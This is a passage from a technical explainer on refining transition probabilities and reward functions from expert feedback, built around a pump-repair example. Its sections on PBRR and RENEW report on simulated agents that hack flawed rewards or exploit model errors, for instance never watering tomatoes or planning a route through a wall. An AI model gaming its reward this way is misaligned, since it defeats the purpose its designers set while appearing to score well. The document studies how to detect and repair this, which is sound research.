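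4. Do the same for the next level, and keep cycling through the levels until δ stops improving.
5. If δ is still negative, start again from new random values.

Within a run, the largest violation never grows as long as the policy after the first action stays the same. Each linear program can keep the probabilities it was given, so it can't return a smaller gap. But if the new probabilities change a later decision, the program has to recompute the Q-values, and the gap could shrink.

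A run may still fail to find a suitable model when one exists. Suppose the mechanic says "repair it", and the run starts with p and q both at 0. Repair is worth −10, which is 68 less than Replace. Raising only p doesn't help because every started pump would stop before morning, and raising only q doesn't help because no pump would start. Raising both to 1 would make Repair worth 90, but the program never changes both at once. A random start is very unlikely to set both to exactly 0, but a larger model can have less obvious points where no single change helps. Khan relies on repeated restarts to escape them, which works only if there is enough time.

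The expert's choices may also contradict each other. Suppose the mechanic would replace a pump whose service is worth 50 but repair an identical one whose service is worth 150. No probabilities can justify both choices, because the extra reliability of a new pump matters more when service is worth more. Even in the best model the program can find, each chosen action is worse than the alternative by 15. A reviewer who sees a negative δ can therefore tell that the choices conflict or the search failed, but not which choice was the mistake.

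### The largest gap and the smallest change

Suppose the program fixes q at 0.9 and the value of Replace at 58. The gap in favour of Replace is then 68 − 90p, which is largest when p = 0. The program would therefore choose a model in which repairs never start the pump, although the mechanic said only that he would replace this one.

Lowering p to 0.68/0.9, or about 0.756, where the two actions tie, is enough to satisfy him. If the true p is 0.7, this change removes most of the error, while p = 0 is much further from the truth than the original 0.9. Both models can recommend the right action tonight, but they would behave very differently if prices changed. With p = 0, the planner would pay up to 108 for a new pump before considering a repair, although with the true p it should pay no more than 45.

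Khan's objective does not keep the new model close to the old one, and because the procedure starts from random values, it ignores the original estimates and any records behind them. An implementer could instead minimise the change in the probabilities while requiring a small positive gap, since the planner might still choose Repair in a tie. However, lowering q instead of p would also satisfy the mechanic, so choosing between such corrections takes further evidence. *Iterative Model Refinement of Recommender MDPs Based on Expert Feedback* (Khan, Poupart and Agosta, 2013), the conference version of this work, suggests combining experts' choices with observed transitions in future.

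### Refining a factored model

For models with too many states to list, Khan gives a factored version that works with families of parameters. Each family contains the probabilities of one variable's values, given the few variables that influence it. In course advising, for example, the grade in a course may depend only on the grades in its prerequisites.

Levels no longer separate the parameters, because the same family can apply at several stages. But a run observes each variable at most once, so each path uses at most one probability from any family. With the other families fixed, the Q-value is again linear:

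$$Q(s,a) = c_0 + \sum_{o,x} c(o,x)\,P(X_i' = o \mid \mathrm{par}(X_i) = x)$$

Here o is a possible result for variable i, and x is a combination of values of the variables that influence i. The program alternates between families as it did between levels.

It still needs the Q-values, and it can't compute them exactly for millions of states. Khan therefore adapts Monte Carlo value iteration, a method that other researchers had designed for POMDPs with continuous states. It stores plans in a policy graph, where each node is an action and each arrow is a possible result that leads to the next action:

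1. Start with one node for each action and no arrows.
2. Take a sample of states. For each state, action and possible result, simulate several runs from the next state, starting at every existing node. Record the node with the highest average reward.
3. For each sampled state, add a node for the best action, with arrows to the nodes recorded for its results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the plans cover the whole horizon.

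The program can then simulate these plans to estimate the value of any state and the coefficients c(o, x). The sample should include the states that can follow those the expert commented on, because their values directly affect the constraints.

With a factored model, one choice by the expert can also correct several decisions. Suppose the pump model has a single success rate for repairs of old parts, wrongly set at 0.9. The mechanic says he would replace a pump with an old part and a normal load. If the program lowers the shared rate to just under 0.756, the value of repairing a pump with an old part and a heavy load falls from 62 to about 50, so the planner replaces those pumps too. A flat model has separate probabilities for the two loads, so the mechanic's choice for a normal load would not change the probability for a heavy one.

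### Learning from the choice of a diagnostic test

Khan, Poupart and Agosta (2011), in *Automated Refinement of Bayes Networks' Parameters based on Test Ordering Constraints*, had already studied a one-step version of the problem. Their model is a Bayesian network, which in this case connects the possible causes of a fault to the results of tests. The expert chooses which test to run next. The researchers assume that he picks the one expected to leave the least uncertainty about the cause, which they measure by the Gini impurity:

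$$GI(C \mid T) = \sum_t P(t) \sum_c P(c \mid t)\,\big[1 - P(c \mid t)\big]$$

The impurity is zero if the test always identifies the cause. In the pump example, a clogged filter causes 80% of stalls and a worn bearing causes 20%. Suppose the mechanic hears grinding in 90% of pumps with worn bearings and 10% of those with clogged filters, while the water flow is low in 70% of pumps with clogged filters and 30% of those with worn bearings. Listening would reduce the impurity from 0.32 to about 0.15, but measuring the flow would reduce it only to about 0.29. If the mechanic measures the flow first, his choice contradicts these figures, and the constraint requires a model where the flow is at least as informative as the sound.

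The region that satisfies such a constraint can consist of separate pieces. Low flow is informative if it is much more or much less common with a clogged filter than with a worn bearing. Between these cases, there is a point where it is equally common with both causes and the test is useless. A search that moves in small steps could get stuck in the wrong piece.

The researchers solve this by adding the parameters and the constraint to the network as random variables. Each parameter gets a prior distribution. The constraint is a yes-or-no variable, and the probability that it is satisfied depends on π, the impurity of the rejected test minus that of the chosen one. The strict version sets this probability to max(0, π), so it rules out any model that breaks the constraint. The paper's definition of π swaps the two tests, so implementers should follow the paper's inequality for the constraint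 instead.

The program fixes the constraint variable at "satisfied" and explores the parameters by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly draws a new random value for one unknown while holding the others constant. The program rejects values that break a constraint and returns the most probable set of parameters it finds. Two faster versions give up exact sampling. One accepts a new value only if it makes the parameters more probable, and the other moves on to the next parameter after too many rejections.

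### Records and mistaken experts

Unlike the MDP method, the Bayesian network can combine an expert's choices with recorded cases. Khan also added a permissive version of the constraint, with probability (π + 1)/2, which makes violations less likely without ruling them out. He states that the two versions return the same parameters once the search converges, but the parameters may differ when the program also uses records.

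For example, we can apply the same idea to the mechanic's choice of Replace, with every p equally likely at first, q at 0.9 and π = (68 − 90p)/100. The most probable values of p are:

| Constraint | Log: 9 successes in 10 | Log: 900 successes in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.66 | 0.754 |
| Permissive | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Both strict results are more sensible than p = 0, because the log raises the estimate. But the strict version caps p at 0.756, however many successful repairs the log contains. The permissive version barely changes p, and the planner still recommends Repair.

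Khan's other approach is to estimate how often experts make mistakes. The network has one variable for the true constraint and another for what the expert appeared to say, linked by a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate. Suppose the mechanic's choice is wrong one time in ten and the constraint is either true or false. With the shorter log, p = 0.756 is more than four times as probable as p = 0.9, so the program would change p to 0.756 to match the mechanic's choice. With the longer log, it would keep p at 0.9. This behaviour seems right, although someone still has to supply the error rates.

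### Measuring whether the model improved

Khan evaluates a refined MDP with three measures. The KL divergence measures how far its probabilities Q are from the true ones P:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

He divides this by the divergence of the initial model, so a ratio below 1 means that refinement brought the model closer to the truth. Policy agreement is the share of states where the refined and true models recommend the same action. Policy value is the reward that the refined policy earns under the true probabilities. For a pump with a true p of 0.7, the results would be:

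| Model's p | KL divergence | Recommendation | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (original) | 0.154 | Repair | 53 |
| 0.75 | 0.006 | Replace | 58 |
| 0 | Infinite | Replace | 58 |

Policy agreement and policy value can't distinguish the last two models, even though p = 0 is absurd. An evaluation must therefore also include the divergence. Computing it requires a known true model, which researchers can create in experiments.

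The 2011 study used a network with three causes and three tests. Khan and colleagues compared the refined network with 100 sampled models that would lead to the same test choices as the true one. On average, the network diverged less from these models when it was refined with constraints alone than with data alone, and least when it was refined with both. The only data were the results of the diagnostic sessions that supplied the constraints, so the result does not show that experts' choices are better than a large set of records.

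For MDPs, Khan and colleagues began with a synthetic recommender with four tests and randomly generated transitions and rewards. All three measures improved as the program received more constraints, and the trends were similar for larger models.

They then built a diagnostic problem with four causes and four tests. Each test carried a small penalty, a wrong diagnosis a large penalty, and a correct diagnosis a large reward. The factored version did better than the flat one, which satisfied the constraints but ended up further from the true model than it had started. The researchers attribute this to the flat version being unable to preserve the problem's structure. The objective may also have contributed, since the pump example shows that maximising the gap can move a probability far past its true value. The factored version used the same objective, but its shared parameters left less freedom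 for such changes.

Monte Carlo value iteration gave worse results than exact calculation on all three measures. In this test, the sample included the states reachable from the constraints and half of the rest. Larger samples produced better models.

### The manufacturing network

The largest experiment used records of fault diagnosis in manufacturing. Over seven weeks, 157 sessions produced a network of 115 tests and 82 causes. Only 20 sessions showed the order of tests well enough to provide constraints, 32 in total. Removing the parts of the network without constraints left 54 tests and 30 causes in seven separate sub-networks. The largest had 15 tests, 10 causes and more than 14 million states.

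Because the true probabilities were unknown, the researchers sampled 100 "true" models from the region that the 32 constraints allowed. They gave the program subsets of the constraints and measured how close the resulting MDP came to the sampled models. Even a few constraints brought it closer, although policy agreement varied widely because they checked only 100 random states.

This shows that some of an expert's choices can help recover a model consistent with the rest. But every sampled model satisfied the constraints by design, so the experiment can't show whether the refined model predicted real faults better. Because of the approximation, the program often found no model that satisfied the constraints. It then reported the model with the smallest violation after 10 random restarts.

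The constraints came from session logs of the tests an expert chose, not from experts who had read an explanation and rejected it. The experiment therefore covers only the last step of the process, from a choice to a revised model. Logged choices are also ambiguous. A technician may run a test first because the equipment is already on the bench, and the program would treat this as evidence that the test is informative.

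### Later work on demonstrations

Khan did not address the case where rewards and transition probabilities are both uncertain, leaving it for future research. *Refining Diagnostic POMDPs with User Feedback* (Khan, Poupart and Agosta, 2010) had earlier suggested using feedback to constrain both, along with observation probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) has since relaxed some of Khan's assumptions by estimating rewards and transition probabilities together from observed behaviour. In a synthetic MDP and a transfer task, this approach needed fewer samples and estimated both more accurately.

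*Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (2023) also addresses Khan's case of known rewards and unknown transition probabilities. Its method learns a distribution over transition functions instead of a single estimate, and every sample from this distribution leads to a near-optimal policy. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (2024) uses expert demonstrations to refine an estimate of the true dynamics, whereas standard methods rely on maximum likelihood alone. For the pump, a distribution over p would reflect the evidence better than a single value, because the mechanic's choice is compatible with every value up to 0.756.

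### Asking which prediction is more realistic

All these methods infer probabilities from actions, so they need an expert who acts well. A more direct approach is to show people two predictions and ask which is more realistic. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) does this for world models, which are learned transition functions, usually neural networks. A planner may exploit the model's errors. In a simulated maze, for example, it may plan a route through a wall because the model wrongly predicts that this is possible.

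The question has to be about realism. If people chose the better performance, they might prefer the route through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner. The method uses no rewards, so errors in the rewards can't distort the transition probabilities, whereas they can in Khan's method.

The program first computes the log-likelihood ℓ of each predicted run σ by adding the logarithms of its transition probabilities. It then models the chance that a person prefers one run to another:

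$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

Training adjusts the world model to make the recorded preferences more probable. Many predictions are already correct, so comparing random ones wastes effort. RENEW therefore focuses on uncertain cases:

1. Train several versions of the world model and measure how much their predictions disagree.
2. Select starting states at random, favouring those with more disagreement.
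3. Generate alternative predictions from each state and collect preferences between them.
4. Train the models on these preferences, measure the disagreement again, and repeat.

In the experiments, each comparison covered a single transition. Instead of asking people for preferences, Bhamidipaty and colleagues used a program that always chose the prediction closer to the correct one. Even with such reliable preferences, learning a world model from scratch by comparing random predictions took about a million preferences to reach errors comparable to those of a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions.

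Repairing an existing model took far fewer. The researchers trained maze models on 500 transitions and then gave them 1,600 preferences. The table shows the average percentage of transitions that each model predicted correctly:

| Maze size | Before repair | Random comparisons | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
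| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW's advantage over random comparisons is smaller in the two larger mazes, where the confidence intervals overlap. In another test with 100,000 preferences, RENEW roughly halved the remaining error on a small sliding-tile puzzle. On Sokoban, a box-pushing game, random comparisons made the original model worse, while RENEW improved it. The researchers suggest random comparisons can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

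Targeting uncertainty didn't always help. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, random comparisons gave lower errors when the program compared two predictions at a time. Disagreement between models was a less reliable sign of error on these tasks. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured only prediction errors and uncertainty, so we don't yet know whether a planner makes better decisions with a repaired model.

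Such comparisons work well for finding impossible events, such as walking through a wall, but they may not help much with estimating a probability like p. If the true p is 0.7 and we ask mechanics whether a repaired pump is more likely to start or to stay stalled, all of them should choose starting. Under the formula above, the probability of that answer is p, so the program would raise p towards 1. It would arrive at 0.7 only if 70% of the answers favoured starting.

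## Correcting the reward function

A mechanic may accept every probability in the model but still disagree with the planner and want to replace a stalled pump. If the mechanic's only objection is that the model leaves out the flooded cellar, the reward function is the part to correct.

Let d be the penalty for a pump that isn't running in the morning. The pump is stopped with probability 0.19 after a repair and 0.02 after a replacement, so the Q-values become:

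- Q(Repair) = 71 − 0.19d
- Q(Replace) = 58 − 0.02d

Each unit of penalty reduces Repair's lead of 13 by 0.17, so Replace becomes optimal once d exceeds 13/0.17, or about 76.5, if p and q both stay at 0.9.

Other changes to the rewards would satisfy the mechanic too. If a running pump is worth u, a stopped one is worth w and a replacement costs c, his choice requires:

$$0.17\,(u - w) \ge c - 10$$

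The current values give 17 on the left and 30 on the right. A program could raise u to 176.5, lower w to −76.5, or lower c to 27. The first two changes lead to the same recommendations for any single morning, because only the difference between u and w matters. Lowering c changes the supplier's price in the model, which makes the model wrong if a new pump really costs 40.

Unlike the constraint on pq, this inequality is linear, so an ordinary linear program can find the best solution without random restarts.

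### Inferring rewards from a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding rewards that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell studied it for MDPs in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), including the case where the transition probabilities and the entire policy are known. In the basic version, rewards depend only on the state, so the immediate reward is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison. A policy π is then optimal exactly when:

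$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

P_π is the table of next-state probabilities under the policy, and P_a is the same table if the agent takes action a in every state. The inverse matrix contains the discounted occupancy frequencies from each starting state, so multiplying it by the rewards R gives each state's value under the policy. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those of any other action. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives such conditions from the Bellman equation.

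If a reviewer comments on only a few states instead of supplying a whole policy, the planner's later decisions may change along with the rewards, so the constraints are no longer linear. A program could alternate between computing the policy and adjusting the rewards, much as Khan's program alternates between groups of probabilities.

Even a complete policy is compatible with many reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. If the rewards for service and both bills are zero, Repair and Replace are each worth 0, so choosing Replace is technically optimal.

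### Margins, penalties and priors

Ng and Russell choose among the possible rewards by optimisation. In the version in course slides from Brown University (2024), the program maximises the total difference in value between the policy's actions and the alternatives. The rewards need an upper limit because scaling them up would otherwise increase this difference indefinitely. The program can also subtract λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states.

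The pump example shows how sensitive the answer is to λ. Suppose the two bills are fixed and the values of a running pump, u, and a stopped pump, w, can each lie between −1,000 and 1,000. The lead of Replace is 0.17(u − w) − 30, so each extra unit of difference adds 0.17 to the lead and λ to the penalty. If λ is below 0.17, the program sets u to 1,000 and w to −1,000. If λ is above 0.17, it chooses the smallest difference that satisfies the mechanic, 176.5, but does not determine u and w individually. Neither result depends on the modeller's original 100.

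A prior lets a program take account of what people knew beforehand. Suppose one cellar in five would suffer flood damage of 100, the others none, and the mechanic picks the wrong action one time in ten. After he chooses Replace, the probability of the damage rises from 0.2 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. A program that adopts the most probable reward function sets the penalty at 100 and recommends Replace, while one that averages the two possibilities sets it at 69, which is below 76.5, and still recommends Repair. Averaging maximises expected utility for a single decision, so one choice by a fallible mechanic isn't quite enough to change the advice.

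In their 2004 paper on *apprenticeship learning*, Abbeel and Ng describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features and don't guarantee that their algorithms will find the expert's true reward. That may be acceptable when the aim is to imitate the expert, but it is a more serious limitation for a reviewer who wants the corrected model to give good advice about pumps the mechanic has never seen.

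### Repairing a stated reward

A modeller who has already written a reward function has usually got most of it right. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the stated reward r̂ and learn a correction g that they add to it. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, such as an earlier policy or a simple heuristic:

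1. Start with a correction of zero.
2. Train a policy on the stated reward plus the current correction.
3. Generate runs from this policy and from the reference policy, and ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a new correction to all the preferences collected so far, and return to step 2.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy scores well on the stated reward but defeats the reward's purpose. Comparing such a policy with even a mediocre reference policy tends to expose the behaviour that people dislike.

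Step 4 minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r + g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|} \sum_{D^+} \big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|} \sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2$$

The total correction over a run τ is g(τ). The first term is small when the corrected reward makes the recorded preferences probable. It computes this probability with the same S-shaped formula as RENEW, but with total rewards in place of log-likelihoods. The paper's printed version of this term lacks a minus sign, which implementers need to add. The second term penalizes any correction to either run in the pairs that the stated reward already ranked correctly (D⁺). For the pairs that the stated reward ranked wrongly (D⁻), the third term penalizes changes to the better run, so the program mostly lowers the reward of the worse one.

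This bias toward lowering rewards suits a stated reward that is too optimistic, such as the pump's reward when it leaves out the flood. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gradually reduce λ₁ and λ₂ so that the preferences can eventually override the assumption.

The pump example also shows why the runs should be long. The stated reward ranks the four possible mornings in the order repaired and running (90), replaced and running (60), repaired and stopped (−10), and replaced and stopped (−40). Including flood damage of 100 lowers the last two to −110 and −140 but leaves the order unchanged. An owner who compares single mornings will therefore rank every pair the same way the stated reward does, and the second term will keep the correction at zero.

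Now suppose he compares 100 repaired pumps with 100 replaced ones. The stated totals are 7,100 and 5,800, but floods reduce them to 5,200 and 5,600. He prefers the replacements, which reveals the error, but the program may still correct the wrong thing. The smallest correction that satisfies the third term subtracts about 68 for each of the 19 pumps that stopped after a repair and nothing for the 2 that stopped after a replacement. A stopped pump would flood the cellar in either case, but the comparison records only which group was better.

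### Results of reward repair

The researchers tested PBRR on four simulated problems with flawed rewards:

| Problem | Flaw in the stated reward | Resulting behaviour | Reference policy | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns at low infection rates | Imitates real policies | 192 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts too much weight on treatment cost | Sacrifices the patient's health | Imitates a few expert examples | 5,760 |
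| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Automated cars block the slip road | Imitates a few human drivers | 300 |
| Watering tomatoes | Dry tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler | Never waters them all | Waters only some | 100 |

One baseline used the stated reward but kept the policy close to the reference policy. Two others used preferences to learn a reward from scratch. The last two learned an additive correction to the stated reward, as PBRR does, but with the ordinary preference loss. One of these, residual reward modelling, collected preferences on the pairs where its predictions were most uncertain.

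After two corrections, PBRR did much better than every baseline on all the problems except traffic, where it matched one of the methods that learned from scratch. With the full preference budget, it matched or beat every baseline on every problem. It also beat the reference policy each time and remained competitive when the researchers replaced that policy with a randomly initialised one. On all the problems except traffic, its advantage over each baseline was statistically significant in at least one round.

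Both parts of the method contributed. With the ordinary loss, PBRR was less stable and scored lower, partly because the corrected reward overvalued poor actions taken by the reference policy. Adding the new loss to the residual methods didn't make them as efficient as PBRR, except on traffic. In the insulin task, the stated reward is too low for some good treatments, which breaks the optimism assumption, yet PBRR still did best. However, training an insulin policy on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every exploitable error.

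The averages come from only three random seeds, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences based on regret, which measures how far each run's decisions fall short of the best ones. The experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward.

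### Asking about the uncertain feature

The person giving feedback in PBRR doesn't have to know what is wrong with the reward. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) argues that people would teach more efficiently if they could see the gaps in an agent's understanding, and proposes an experiment to compare ways of explaining rewards. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests a form of this idea with a robot that carries a cup of coffee across a table.

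The robot learns from demonstrations, which may not show everything the person cares about. Someone who concentrates on keeping the cup upright may pass a laptop at varying distances. This could mean that the distance is unimportant, or that controlling everything at once was too difficult. Merker and colleagues express the problem by giving each feature φ_i two numbers, its true weight θ_i and the demonstrator's attention to it, β_i:

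$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

If the attention β_i is zero, every value of the weight θ_i fits the demonstrations equally well. Similarly, if a mechanic sometimes repaired and sometimes replaced pumps in cellars, we couldn't tell whether he didn't care about floods or hadn't noticed where the pumps were.

Their program, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), has four steps:

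1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare this with simulated demonstrations in which the feature did or did not matter, and find the most probable set of neglected features.
3. Name those features in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and ask for more demonstrations.
4. Learn the weights from both sets. The program gives the neglected features little weight in the original demonstrations and a lot in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

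The program can ask only about features on its list, so if "cellar" isn't there, it will never ask about floods. In one simulation, the researchers added four irrelevant objects and used a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. This should reduce pointless questions, but a filter can also remove a feature that matters to a particular user.

In the simulations, ASQ started with 10 demonstrations and requested up to five more. In all four cases where the demonstrations neglected one feature, it recovered better rewards than asking about random features did. Its advantage varied when the demonstrations neglected two.

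### Did the explanation improve the correction?

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand. Merker and colleagues told them that the cup should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, and reminded them of this before each condition. Every participant gave demonstrations under three conditions, in varying order:

- **No guidance:** the robot only asked for demonstrations.
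- **Watching the robot:** it first carried out the task using its current reward.
- **Explanation:** it named the feature it was uncertain about.

In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a task where the robot had underspecified the distance to a person and three for a task where it had underspecified the distance to the laptop. The researchers added these to a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how the quality of the learned reward changed. They measured quality by the true reward of the movements chosen using the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards.

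| | No guidance | Watching the robot | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward quality | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Quality differed significantly between the explanation condition and each of the others (p < 0.001), although an improvement of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some participants liked watching the robot because it gave them a specific movement to correct.

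The main comparison also gave the explanation condition an advantage, because only that condition used the special weighting from step 4. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, those from the explanation condition lowered the quality by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When they applied the special weighting to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The study therefore supports combining explanation with the special weighting, but it doesn't show that the explanation condition produced better demonstrations.

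Merker and colleagues reply that the weighting is justified only when the program has directed people's attention to a known feature. This is reasonable, and people seem to have responded to the explanations. After an explanation, most reported emphasising the feature it named, and their demonstrations varied more on the other features. After watching the robot, they often misidentified the feature it had neglected. A small sample could easily miss a modest effect on the demonstrations themselves.

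The result is more relevant to model correction than the earlier trust ratings are, because it measures how people's feedback changed the reward. But the explanation always identified the right feature in the study. If ASQ had identified the wrong one, the program would also have weighted the new demonstrations wrongly, and the study didn't test how much harm that would cause.

### Learning from people's judgements of explanations

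People can also correct the explanation itself. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car whose training data include drivers stopping for pedestrians with dogs, but no examples of a dog alone. The data are consistent with a reward for stopping only for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for every object, including leaves.

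A tester asks the program to explain the reward in a familiar state, where a person is crossing with a dog. The program answers with the reward and a score for each feature's influence on it. If the dog's own score is low, the tester can infer that the car may not stop for a dog alone, although nobody has had to stage that situation. (Reward decomposition doesn't show which facts produced each reward.)

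The tester approves the explanation, supplies the correct scores, or chooses between explanations from two candidate reward functions. After a choice, the program keeps only the reward functions whose explanations are closer to the chosen one than to the other, then repeats the test. With a linear reward and random pairs of explanations, each choice removes half the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices remove about 99%. Mahmud and colleagues also prove that one exact explanation is enough. This is not very helpful, because the exact explanation of a linear reward is the list of its weights, and a tester who could supply that list could have written the reward function.

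They compared three kinds of explanation in five simulated domains. Gradient explanations show how much the reward would change if a feature increased, and whether it would go up or down. Saliency maps show only the size of the change. The third kind, LIME, fits a simple model to nearby states. The table shows the average reward in new situations when the tester chose between explanations:

| Domain | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
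|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a road | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Without explanations, more data of the original kind stopped improving accuracy after 128 examples for linear rewards and 1,024 for nonlinear ones. In the dog problem, saliency maps were far more harmful than having no explanations, because a tester could confirm that dogs mattered without revealing whether stopping for them was good or bad. An explanation of the pump's rewards should likewise indicate whether a stopped pump brings a penalty or a bonus, not just that it matters.

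The theory assumes that testers never choose wrongly, and the experimental results are averages over 60 random seeds, with no study of human testers. The method used 64 choices for linear rewards and 256 for nonlinear ones, which is a lot of work for a busy mechanic. In a follow-up, *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (2024), Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose collecting feedback on both behaviour and explanations, and plan to use natural-language explanations.

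*Tell me why* (2024) describes a method that combines preferences between runs with explanations of individual steps. It learns while the agent is training, whereas Mahmud and colleagues' method learns from a fixed dataset, and it doesn't require features that people can understand. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments. Judgements about features of states and actions generally gave better results than ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. But the simulation computed these judgements by averaging the true rewards of similar states, and a person could hardly make 10,000 judgements that precise.

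### When a reward correction hides a transition error

All these methods can make the planner agree with the reviewer for the wrong reason. Suppose the pump is old, its true p is 0.7, and a stopped pump does no damage. The mechanic correctly chooses Replace. A program that can change only the rewards corrects tonight's advice by adding a penalty of 77 for a stopped pump.

Asking the mechanic about other prices won't expose the mistake. With the true p, he should replace the pump whenever a new one costs less than 45. If the program raises the penalty to about 106, its limit becomes 10 + 0.17 × 206, which is also 45. The planner and the mechanic then agree at every price, and 106 looks like a plausible estimate of flood damage.

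The error appears when the planner uses the same rewards elsewhere. For a pump with a new part, p really is 0.9 and Repair is the better action. With the false penalty, the planner values Repair at about 51 and Replace at about 56, so it replaces the pump. The penalty also affects decisions later in the night. Once a pump has started, a standby that takes over if the pump stops is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. The altered model values the standby at about 20.6, so the planner would pay 15 for it. The model also still predicts that 81 of 100 repaired old pumps will be running in the morning, when the true figure is 63.

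Similarly, the agent in the tomato problem sees tomatoes as watered when they are not. The fault is in its observations, but a penalty for standing at the sprinkler can still improve its behaviour. That penalty could cause trouble if the agent later had a good reason to go there. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) addresses the related problem of misspecified rewards when people's expectations don't match what happens.

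The program needs more than the reviewer's preferred action to tell the two kinds of error apart. It could ask the mechanic how many of 100 such pumps he would expect to be running after a repair. If he says 63, he disagrees with p or q, and the program should not change the rewards. If he says 81 and would still replace the pump, the program should ask what a stopped pump would cost.

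## Testing a revised model before using it

The mechanic's objection to repairing the old pump rules out the original model, but many corrected models would satisfy him. A program can lower p from 0.9 to 0.756, lower q to 0.756, lower both to 0.825, or keep both at 0.9 and add a penalty of 77 for a stopped pump. Each of the first three corrections lowers pq to about 0.68, where the two actions tie.

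Asking the mechanic about more pumps may still leave several models that fit the answers. Khan notes that different models can recommend the same action in every state, so even an expert's comments on every state might not identify the right model.

### Telling the corrections apart

The four corrections differ in their other predictions:

| Correction | Pumps that start, per 100 repairs | Pumps running in the morning | Value of a standby once the pump has started | Damage from a stopped pump |
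|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower p | 76 | 68 | 10 | 0 |
| Lower q | 90 | 68 | 24.4 | 0 |
| Lower both | 83 | 68 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Add a penalty | 90 | 81 | 17.7 | 77 |

The most direct evidence is a count of how many similar old pumps started after a repair, and how many of those lasted the night. On average, it takes about 22 repairs for these records to favour a lower p over a lower q, or the reverse, by 20 to 1. Distinguishing a lower p from a smaller reduction in both takes about 90 repairs. If the workshop records only whether each pump was running in the morning, it can't tell from the log which probability to lower.

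The reviewer can also ask about a pump that has already started, for which p no longer matters. If the mechanic would pay 20 for a standby that takes over when the pump stops, only the model with a lower q is consistent with his answer. His answer can't distinguish the model that lowers both probabilities from the one that adds a penalty, because the standby is worth almost the same under both. To distinguish those, the reviewer should ask what a failure costs, since the penalty is wrong if there is no cellar to flood when the pump fails.

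The counts may also match none of the four. If 80 of 100 repaired pumps start and 60 are running in the morning, p is about 0.8 and q about 0.75, and the modeller should use those figures.

### Four checks on a revised model

**Do the old constraints still hold?** The program recomputes the Q-values for every choice the expert has made or approved. If a constraint fails, the revised model has reversed a decision he had accepted. Suppose the mechanic approved repairs for pumps with new parts, but the model has a single p for all pumps. Lowering it to 0.7 makes every repair worth 53, so the planner replaces the new-part pumps too. The modeller should give old parts their own success rate. This check works only if someone has recorded the expert's approvals as well as his objections. In large models, the program should also use more simulated runs than it did during refinement, because a constraint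 can appear to hold when the estimated Q-values are slightly wrong.

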